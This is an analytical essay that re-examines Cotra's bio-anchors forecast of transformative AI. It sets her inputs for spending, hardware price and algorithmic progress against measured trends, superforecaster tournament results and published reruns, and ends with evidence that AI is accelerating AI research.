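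Gains from data belong in Cotra's model because her compute requirement falls whenever developers need fewer FLOP for the same result. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses an equally broad definition, which includes data quality and training techniques. But these gains may not carry over to a model that has to work on projects lasting months. Much of the improvement since 2019 came from gathering more of the web and filtering it better, and such a model would need examples or practice environments that the web may not contain.

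Work on utilization is different because it can take great effort and still add nothing to measured algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and clusters get larger. When they succeed, utilization stays about the same, so no progress is measured. Leaving this work out of algorithmic efficiency is right for Cotra's model, which already counts utilization under FLOP per dollar and would otherwise count it twice.

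### Matching old results and reaching new ones

Nearly all these studies measure catch-up, or how much less computation a developer needs to repeat something another model has already done. Cotra needed to estimate the computation for the first transformative model, which would do something no earlier model had done. For several reasons, efficiency improves faster in catch-up than in first-time development.

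One reason MIRI's estimate is higher than those of earlier studies is that its series depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which probably used far more computation than their scores required. If the first model to reach a score uses three times as much computation as necessary, the next efficient model shows a threefold gain even if algorithms have not improved. Removing such models from the series would bring the estimate closer to the earlier ones. MIRI's figure of 16x to 60x describes how quickly competitors can follow an inefficient leader, so it is a poor guide to the quantity Cotra projected.

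Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, has a similar effect. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then 10²⁵ to train a smaller one that learns from its answers and performs equally well. Efficiency appears to improve tenfold if only the second run is counted, but the company needed both. The developer of the first transformative model could not distil it from a better one.

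Distillation can't explain all of the recent progress. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares model families, each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, it finds a more than tenfold saving in computation without distillation or synthetic data. It also attributes a twofold saving to Muon alone, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The tenfold estimate rests on only one test, and developers may have selected training text that resembles it.

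The measure closest to Cotra's definition would be based on how much computation the old algorithms would have needed to match the best new model. This is the first calculation in Davidson's example, and it requires a scaling curve for the old algorithms, which outsiders mostly lack but companies have. Davidson has heard rumours of gains of 10x a year and guesses that companies calculate them this way. He asks the companies to publish the data.

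Other omissions make the measured rates too low. The 2024 study of language models covers only pretraining, so it misses gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, they scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Judged by pretraining loss alone, the Sonnet models would show almost no progress and GPT-4.5 would rank above o3.

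Not all of that improvement was algorithmic. Some came from extra computation for reinforcement learning, and some from the computation that reasoning models use when they answer, which a count of training FLOP leaves out.

The cost of using models has fallen faster still. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure includes gains from chip prices and more efficient serving as well as better models, so it should not replace the 3x or 6x in Cotra's formula. Patel and Han note that leading developers train smaller models on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for training alone, because this makes the models cheaper to run. The practice uses more computation in training, which makes training look less efficient than current algorithms would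 allow.

The evidence suggests that algorithmic efficiency has improved by roughly 2x to 6x a year since 2020, with 3x a reasonable middle value. The low estimates are based on small models and on the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues could identify, and the high ones on combined benchmarks. Even Cotra's fastest projected rate is below this range.

### Algorithms in the models of 2026

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His statement fits the measured rates, given how little computation Anthropic used. The training computation of most of its 2026 models implies growth of at most 1.7x a year since GPT-4. If computation grew 1.7x a year and algorithms improved 3x a year, algorithms would account for 67% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If algorithms improved 6x a year,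 their share would be 77%. For the record-setting runs up to 2025, where computation grew about 4.2x a year, the share at 3x would be only 43%.

Kaplan's disclosure doesn't include a rate. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, notes that Anthropic has not published which algorithms it used or how much each one contributed. Vladimir Nesov, in his reply to backslashN, guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 multiply effective compute by about three.

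Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation it takes to train Claude, according to 自由時報. If researchers overestimate the computation used to train new models but not old ones, they underestimate algorithmic progress. For example, if they overestimated the computation for the newest models in a two-year series by a factor of four, they would halve the measured yearly gain, so a true rate of 6x a year would look like 3x.

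OpenAI's figures suggest that progress sped up in 2026, but they don't separate algorithms from computation. In November the company published the log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. (Cotra now works at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.)

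gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its model of March 2026 combined two years of research in one step. After that it could quickly use computing power that had been waiting for a working method. If the fall since February 2026 is spread over the two preceding years as well, it averages about 0.06 a year. That is still nearly three times the old rate, though larger runs would account for some of it.

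AI systems themselves may be causing part of any acceleration, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. None of the long-run estimates covers enough of 2026 to show such an effect.

### Ceilings meant to last until 2100

Cotra also limited how far algorithms could ever reduce the training requirement. Summaries of her model put the limits at 1 to 5 OOMs, while her own rounded figures run from about 2 to 5. She expected the gains to slow as they approached these limits and to reach them only around 2100.

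The table shows when steady progress would reach each limit. For Cotra's rates, the calculation starts in 2025 and omits the slowdown she built in. For the measured rates, it starts at the end of 2020, because her limits are relative to that year's algorithms.

| Anchor | Halving time | Ceiling | Reached at Cotra's starting rate | Reached at 3x a year | Reached at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
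| Human lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2048 | Early 2025 | Mid-2023 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2045 | Early 2025 | Mid-2023 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2055 | Spring 2027 | Late 2024 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2045 | Spring 2027 | Late 2024 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2052 | Mid-2029 | Early 2026 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2058 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2027 |

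At 3x a year, six years of progress come to 2.9 OOMs, which exceeds the ceilings for the human-lifetime and short-horizon anchors and is just below the next two. At 6x a year, the total is 4.7 OOMs, which is below only the evolution anchor's ceiling. The 44-fold gain in Patel and Han's small models is 1.6 OOMs, which exceeds none of the ceilings in the table.

Measured gains that exceed Cotra's limits don't strictly refute them, because the limits apply to reductions in the computation needed for transformative AI, while the measurements cover text prediction and benchmark scores. A developer might find methods that cut the computation needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of a thousand but do much less for a model that must plan over months. Gains from distillation and better selection of web text are the least likely to carry over.

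The ceilings are still hard to defend at their original levels. Cotra capped improvement at two orders of magnitude over 80 years for the human-lifetime and short-horizon anchors. By the middle estimate, existing models improved that much in just over four years. Keeping the limit requires assuming that less than three quarters of the measured gain, in orders of magnitude, carries over to transformative AI and that no further gains will follow, but progress in 2026 shows no sign of stopping.

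Estimates of how much higher the ceilings should be are mostly guesswork. Patel and Han point out that developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. If synthetic data don't extend that stock, the largest source of gains in their experiments will run out. They didn't test synthetic data and have no particular reason to expect this outcome.

Anyone who corrects Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress also has to decide whether to change her ceilings on total progress. If the rate were 3x a year from the end of 2020 and the ceilings stayed the same, better algorithms would have stopped reducing the compute requirement for two of the six anchors by early 2025, and would stop reducing it for two more in 2027.

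## How other forecasts of the same quantities did

Cotra's projected rate of algorithmic progress was much too low, but others who forecast the same quantities at about the same time also made large errors. The closest comparison is from 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large group of forecasters questions that match three of her inputs.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

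The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general, and the other 80 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in short-term forecasting contests. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them after experts and superforecasters had each held discussions within their own group, and again after the organizers merged groups of the two. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organizers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

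Three of the questions correspond to inputs in Cotra's model:

- How much will developers spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050?
- What will be the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor by the same dates?
- By the end of 2024 and 2030, how much more efficiently than AlexNet will researchers be able to train an image classifier?

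Hadshar converted the answers into Cotra's units and focused on the superforecasters, 31 or 32 of whom answered each question. Only five or six AI specialists answered each one, so her figures for experts include people from other fields.

The two spending forecasts are the most comparable because both include unreleased models and their dates are a year apart. The price question was about a chip's retail price at release, so participants had no reason to allow for bulk discounts or shorter number formats. The efficiency question is the least comparable because it covers one narrow task for six years, whereas Cotra needed rates for transformative AI until 2100.

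Participants gave a 90% interval as well as a best guess. The last two columns of the table use the group's median answer for each end of that interval.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
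| FLOP per dollar | 4×10¹⁷ (2025) | 7×10¹⁷ (2024) | 1.5×10¹⁸ | 3.6×10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Halving time of the training requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |

The superforecasters did worst on spending. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 at an amortized cost of about $40 million, so spending on the largest run passed their median forecast for the end of 2024 at least two years early. At rental prices, GPT-4 cost about $80 million, more than the most aggressive figure. Outsiders couldn't have known this during the tournament, but Hadshar could point it out in her July 2023 comparison.

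These forecasts were further off on the growth rate than on the starting level. At one doubling every 8.4 years, $35 million would grow to about $300 million in 2050. GPT-4.5 probably cost more than that in early 2025. The most aggressive figures reach $1 billion in 2050, the amount Cotra had projected for 2025.

In the teams' reasons that Hadshar quotes, several forecasters took the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. One team thought that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or argued that a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla. The forecasters with higher figures started from what technology companies could afford. Discussion didn't help the experts, who began with much higher spending forecasts than the superforecasters and then lowered them.

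Hadshar concluded in 2023 that Cotra and the superforecasters had both already been too pessimistic about the price of computation, and that Cotra's 2022 revision was bound to prove more accurate than the superforecasters' forecast. She compared their forecasts with an Epoch AI estimate of about 4×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, based on GPU purchase prices. But the superforecasters' 7×10¹⁷ was closer than either of Cotra's figures to what developers paid for computation in 2025, which was roughly 5×10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

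The forecasters were probably lucky. One team noted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, so they predicted prices higher than buyers were already paying. Their 4.1-year halving time was also longer than that of any measured trend.

The superforecasters' forecast of algorithmic progress was closer than Cotra's. Their halving time of 1.6 years is an efficiency gain of 1.54x a year, compared with her 1.22x to 1.41x and measured rates of roughly 2x to 6x. But they were still too cautious, even about image classifiers, for which Hernandez and Brown had already published a halving time of 16 months. Some participants expected that pace to slow because researchers cared more about accuracy or might stop working on the benchmark.

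Much of the superforecasters' advantage over Cotra also comes from the wording of the question. Cotra had lengthened her halving times because she was forecasting transformative AI, and Hadshar estimates that she did so by a factor of about 1.7. The same adjustment would lengthen the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7, in the middle of Cotra's range.

### The superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

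Hadshar then put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, using their 2024 levels for 2025. She kept Cotra's training requirement and all of Cotra's ceilings.

| Probability that the computation for TAI is affordable | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
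| Median year | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

Most of the 40-year difference in the median comes from two rates. The doubling time of spending matters most, followed by the halving time of the price of computation. A rough calculation that ignores the ceilings shows how they compound. With Cotra's inputs, a developer could afford a run of about 4×10³² FLOP in 2050. With the superforecasters' median inputs, it could afford 1.3×10²⁸, which is 32,000 times less:

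32,000x ≈ 130x (slower growth in spending) × 29x (lower spending at the start) × 15x (slower fall in prices) ÷ 1.75x (more FLOP per dollar at the start)

After 2050, the effect of the starting levels stays the same while the effect of the rates keeps growing.

The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress did little to offset this. When Hadshar lengthened their halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, the probabilities hardly changed. A likely reason is that Cotra capped the total gain from algorithmic progress. For the human-lifetime and short-horizon anchors, the cap was two orders of magnitude, which progress would reach in about 11 years at 1.6 years per halving. A faster rate would only bring that date forward.

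The experts' inputs gave similar results, except that their most aggressive figures gave a probability of 51% for 2050, higher than Cotra's. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeats the exercise with a model from Epoch AI that derives the training requirement from how well language models predict text. The superforecasters' inputs delayed transformative AI by two to three decades in that model too, and the largest cause was again slower growth in spending. They forecast growth of 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI had assumed 34% to 91%.

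The superforecasters themselves thought transformative AI was much less likely than these dates imply. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of it by 2070 was 3.75%, about a tenth of the 35% that Cotra's model gives with their inputs. The survey also set a lower bar than Cotra's, a single year of more than 15% world economic growth. Most of them would presumably have rejected her training requirement.

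That disagreement may also have affected their spending forecasts. Cotra assumed that developers would spend heavily because they would see a transformative model as valuable and within reach. Someone who thinks such a model is very unlikely by 2070 has less reason to expect $100 billion training runs. If the superforecasters had accepted Cotra's requirement, they might well have forecast more spending. The median of 2090 therefore combines that requirement with spending forecasts from people who did not accept it, and few people would hold both views.

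### Two forecasts of a slowdown

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that the growth of training computation could not last. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used by record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5x a year. If that trend continued to the end of 2025, training a single model would take every GPU in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that cost, chip supply and the difficulty of engineering such large runs would force growth to slow well before the end of the decade, and thought the slowdown might already have begun.

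They were right about that trend. Growth of 11.5x a year from GPT-3 would have produced a training run of about 6×10²⁸ FLOP in 2025, 120 times as large as Grok 4's. Growth was slower than that but still very fast, and the largest known run grew about 1,700-fold over five years. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which cites their argument, gives a doubling time of about six months since the start of the deep learning era, and developers roughly kept up that pace until 2025.

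Computation had not become unaffordable by 2026 either. The leading developers had the money and chips for runs larger than Grok 4's but used them for other things. CSET's broader warning that AI could not rely exclusively on more computation for another decade has held up better. Kaplan attributes most of Anthropic's recent progress to algorithms.

Cottier made a more precise forecast at the start of 2023, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). He estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. The most expensive was Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, at $3.3 million. Across all the systems, cost had grown 3.1x a year, which would have taken the record to about $60 million by the start of 2025. Cottier raised this to $200 million because he thought his cost estimates were biased. After considering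 other people's views as well, he settled on $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion.

Cottier's spending forecast was the most accurate. It comes to roughly $460 million in 2025 dollars, and Epoch AI's later estimates are about $400 million for GPT-4.5 and $490 million for Grok 4. He had an easier task than Cotra, since he was forecasting two years ahead instead of five, and the top of his interval was 27 times the bottom. The comparison also favours him because he and Epoch AI both calculate cost from the purchase price of hardware, which gives lower figures than the rental prices Cotra used.

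Cottier projected that costs would grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6x, after 2025, somewhat faster than Cotra's 1.3x to 1.4x. He based this partly on 25 unusually large systems released since 2015, whose cost had grown at that rate, and saw it as consistent with the slowdown that CSET and Cotra expected. But AlphaGo Zero cost so much in 2017 that no later system cost more for about four years. Such an early outlier makes later growth look slow, and it may also explain why the superforecasters thought costs had stopped rising. When Cottier and colleagues revisited the question in 2024 with a different selection of models, they found growth of 2.4x a year.

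### Whether forecasters generally expect too little

Forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue also tended to be too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

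The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by that September. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that he had placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by 2026.

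Reviews of this kind could exaggerate the error if people mostly revisit forecasts that failed strikingly. The choice of forecasts can also reverse the direction of the error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, four had failed because they overestimated progress, such as a prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

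The best protection against this problem is a list of questions fixed before the answers were known, such as the tournament's 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 that had resolved by 2025. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given it 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But both groups had expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

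The researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier set of forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters again underestimated benchmark scores by the most, while the Metaculus forecasting community was among the best calibrated. Selective reviewing can't explain these results, but they are less independent than they look because the same improvements in language models raised scores on many benchmarks at once.

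The evidence of a shared bias is weaker for the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar chose the three tournament questions because they matched the model, before most of the answers were known, so selection bias is a minor concern. But the superforecasters, about 30 in all, had discussed their answers and shared some of the same faulty data, so their medians provide much less evidence than 30 independent forecasts would. The medians were badly wrong about spending but about right on the level of FLOP per dollar. Cottier's spending figure for 2025 was close, and so was the training computation that Cotra's inputs implied.

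Extending past trends would not have reliably avoided these errors. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat simple extrapolation across the resolved questions, but for training runs the result depends on which trend a forecaster extends. CSET's 3.4-month doubling time overshoots the largest run of 2025 by a factor of 120, while the trend in Cottier's data gives about an eighth of what Grok 4 cost. Cotra came closer on spending by also considering how much companies such as Google could afford.

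## Rerunning the forecast with measured inputs

Spending, hardware and algorithms affect Cotra's date only through their product, effective compute. Her rates from 2025 onwards multiply to about 2.5x a year, taking 1.32x for algorithms, which is near the middle of her range:

1.41x (spending) × 1.32x (computation per dollar) × 1.32x (algorithms) = 2.5x

Measured growth was far faster than Cotra projected. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 4x to 5x a year up to 2025, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grew about 13.5x a year (4.5 × 3), an increase Cotra expected to take almost three years.

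Published totals are somewhat lower. John Crox, who updated a successor to Cotra's model in 2025, got about 12x a year, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives 10.7x. Both use Epoch AI's estimate of 3x for algorithms, so they differ only on physical computation. Crox uses roughly 4x, the low end of what Epoch AI measured directly. Alexander multiplies the growth rates of spending, computation per dollar and training-run length to get 3.6x, close to the 3.65x in Epoch AI's own breakdown.

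13.5x a year is only 0.1 orders of magnitude more than 10.7x. The uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency is larger. If it improved by 2x to 6x a year, effective compute grew by 9x to 27x a year.

Alexander also writes that Cotra expected AI to get 3.6x better every year, but her inputs don't produce that number. Even with her fastest rate of algorithmic progress, they imply total growth of only 2.6x a year after 2025, while the steep rise she projected from 2020 to 2025 implies at least 5x a year. Alexander may have copied the wrong number, since 3.6x is also his figure for measured growth in physical computation.

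The error makes algorithms look like a bigger part of the shortfall. Measured in orders of magnitude, better algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6x and 10.7x, but only a little over half of the gap between 2.5x and 10.7x.

### A requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP

Take again the example of a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 7.4 OOMs above Cotra's figure for 2025, and start the count in the middle of that year. If growth is steady, the time needed to close the gap is

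years = 7.4 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Rates used | Growth in effective compute | OOMs per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's projection | 1.87x × 1.32x = 2.5x | 0.39 | 18.9 | 2044 |
| Measured rate for algorithms only | 1.87x × 3x = 5.6x | 0.75 | 9.9 | 2035 |
| Measured rate for physical computation only | 4.5x × 1.32x = 5.9x | 0.77 | 9.6 | 2035 |
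| Measured rates for both | 4.5x × 3x = 13.5x | 1.13 | 6.5 | 2032 |

The measured rates close the gap to any compute requirement almost three times as fast as the projected rates. Reaching 10³⁰ FLOP takes 3.0 years instead of 8.7, and reaching 10³⁸ FLOP takes 10 years instead of 29.

Alexander concludes that misjudging one parameter can ruin a whole forecast, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's very close. In the example, that correction removes nine of the twelve years of error, but correcting only physical computation removes slightly more. Either correction alone roughly doubles the pace, and adding the other raises the new pace by about half, so the years removed by each correction alone don't sum to the years removed by both together.

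The example understates Alexander's case because it leaves the requirement at 10³⁴ FLOP until 2025, as the placeholder in Cotra's template does, although algorithms had been improving since 2020. At 3x a year from the end of 2020, they would have cut the requirement 140-fold by mid-2025, leaving a gap of 5.3 OOMs. With only algorithms corrected, the gap would close in 7.0 years, compared with 9 to 10 years with only physical computation corrected. With both corrected, it would close in 4.6 years, in early 2030.

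The other is that Cotra's projection for physical computation may be right. Her figure for 2025 was nearly right, and her slower rate applies only after that. The largest known training run has barely grown since Grok 4. If physical computation does grow 1.87x a year from 2025, algorithms are the only large error in the inputs, and the second row of the table applies. Alexander's diagnosis would then be correct, but the corrected date in the example would be 2035, not 2032.

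Some recent progress doesn't fit under either heading. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of it to test-time compute, the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. Its author estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answers that test-time compute provided about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. If so, it moves the date by a couple of years without changing the growth rate. (The reply's main complaint is about the training requirement, which none of these corrections touches.)

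According to the same post, if a rough estimate multiplies five inputs that are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, some of the errors cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. Cotra's errors in the 2025 levels partly cancelled in this way, because spending was too high and computation per dollar was too low. Errors in growth rates matter more, because whatever remains after they partly cancel compounds every year.

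### Two published reruns

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, built at Open Philanthropy, uses Cotra's idea of effective compute but estimates when AI could perform all the tasks in the economy. In the model, AI that can already do some of those tasks speeds up research. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how much research people and machines do, instead of being fixed. Each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

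Davidson's original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5x a year, the same as Cotra's. Crox raised this to about 12x. To make algorithms improve 3x a year, he had research inputs grow 2.4x a year, since 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3. This change alone moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox then re-estimated the compute required for full automation. Davidson's central assumption was that AI that can automate all tasks needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can automate 1% of them. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's scale, full automation would then need about 2×10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude less than the original 10³⁶.

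| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, with different assumptions about slowdowns and the requirement | 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030 |

With Epoch AI's numbers alone, Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives late 2034, not 2030 as Alexander writes. The earlier dates depend on the 2.5% figure, which Crox picked from a range of 1% to 10% and admits is hard to ground in data. That choice alone moved the date further than all the measured trends did. His most aggressive scenario, in which AI can automate every task by the end of 2026, has already failed.

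Crox's results can't simply be read as corrected dates for Cotra's model. Davidson measured the requirement with 2022 algorithms instead of 2020 ones, and he used a central estimate where Cotra averaged over six anchors. Full automation is also a different milestone from being able to afford a training run for TAI. Feedback from AI to research makes the date earlier in every version, including the original. This may partly explain why faster growth made Crox's date only five or six years earlier, compared with twelve in the example above.

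Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, came closer to a direct rerun by editing Cotra's own code. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, obtained these dates for the year when the computation becomes affordable:

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the training requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
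| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% probability | about 2032 | about 2025 | before 2025 |
| 50% probability | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |
| 75% probability | about 2085 | about 2052 | about 2038 |

This rerun also mixes two kinds of correction. Hobbhahn lowered the computing power that a transformative model needs, relative to the brain, by 1.5 orders of magnitude, and he gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. His rates of algorithmic progress were still cautious, since a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years is an improvement of only 1.5x to 1.7x a year. By December 2023 he considered even his aggressive version too slow.

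Nobody seems to have published a run of Cotra's full model that changes only the growth rates to their measured values. Anyone doing so would also have to decide what happens when growth at those rates reaches her ceilings.

### How long the measured rates can last

If physical computation grows 4.5x a year while chips improve at Cotra's rate of 1.32x a year, spending on the largest run has to grow 3.4x a year. Starting from $1 billion in mid-2025, it would reach 1% of American GDP in early 2030, or in late 2030 if it started from the $490 million that Grok 4 is thought to have cost.

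In the example, spending therefore reaches its ceiling about two years before the gap closes. From then on it can grow only as fast as the economy, and effective compute slows from 13.5x to 4.1x a year:

1.03x (spending) × 1.32x (computation per dollar) × 3x (algorithms) = 4.1x

The gap closes in late 2033 instead of early 2032. If spending were capped at 0.2% of GDP, roughly what an Apollo-sized project could spend on a single run, the slowdown would come in 2028 and the gap would close in late 2034.

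Adding Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress makes a much larger difference. She capped the total gain at two orders of magnitude for the short-horizon anchor and three for the medium-horizon anchor. The next table applies these ceilings to the same example, with every trend continuing at full speed until it reaches its ceiling.

| Ceilings applied | Cotra's rates | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|
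| None | 2044 | 2032 |
| Spending at 1% of GDP | 2045 | 2033 |
| Spending at 1% of GDP, algorithms at 3 OOMs | 2045 | 2040 |
| Spending at 1% of GDP, algorithms at 2 OOMs | 2048 | 2048 |

In the last row, correcting the growth rates doesn't change the date. Spending and algorithms both reach their limits before 2048 with either set of rates, though sooner with the faster ones. The rest of the gap closes only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy grows. Hadshar's rerun with the superforecasters' inputs shows much the same effect.

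So a corrected date in the early 2030s requires higher ceilings on algorithmic progress as well as faster rates. There are good reasons to raise the ceilings, but how far to raise them is a judgment about the future that measurements through 2026 can't settle. Cotra's actual curves also flatten before reaching a ceiling, so using them would make most of the dates in the table somewhat later.

Algorithmic progress might fall below 3x a year if growth in physical computation slows, because some algorithms save more computation in larger runs and researchers need computing power to test new ideas. Crox allowed for this in his central scenario, where growth in physical computation falls from about 4x a year to 2.5x by the early 2030s and algorithmic progress falls from 3x to 2.25x. He thought developers could keep up the old pace until about 2030, after which each leading company would have to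 spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for its next generation of models.

### AI-assisted research

Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AI systems will speed up the research that improves them, because she gave each anchor a fixed halving time. This feedback loop could keep algorithmic progress fast even if growth in computation slows. Hobbhahn raised the omission in 2022. His examples were modest, such as AI that finds faster ways to multiply matrices, but he called the loop "a crucial component for AI timelines".

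The most detailed evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

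The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the drop: Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

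METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. That fits Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's training runs are modest in size. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

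Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports no significant acceleration in the company's AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Yet on 29 November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links his remark to faster releases.

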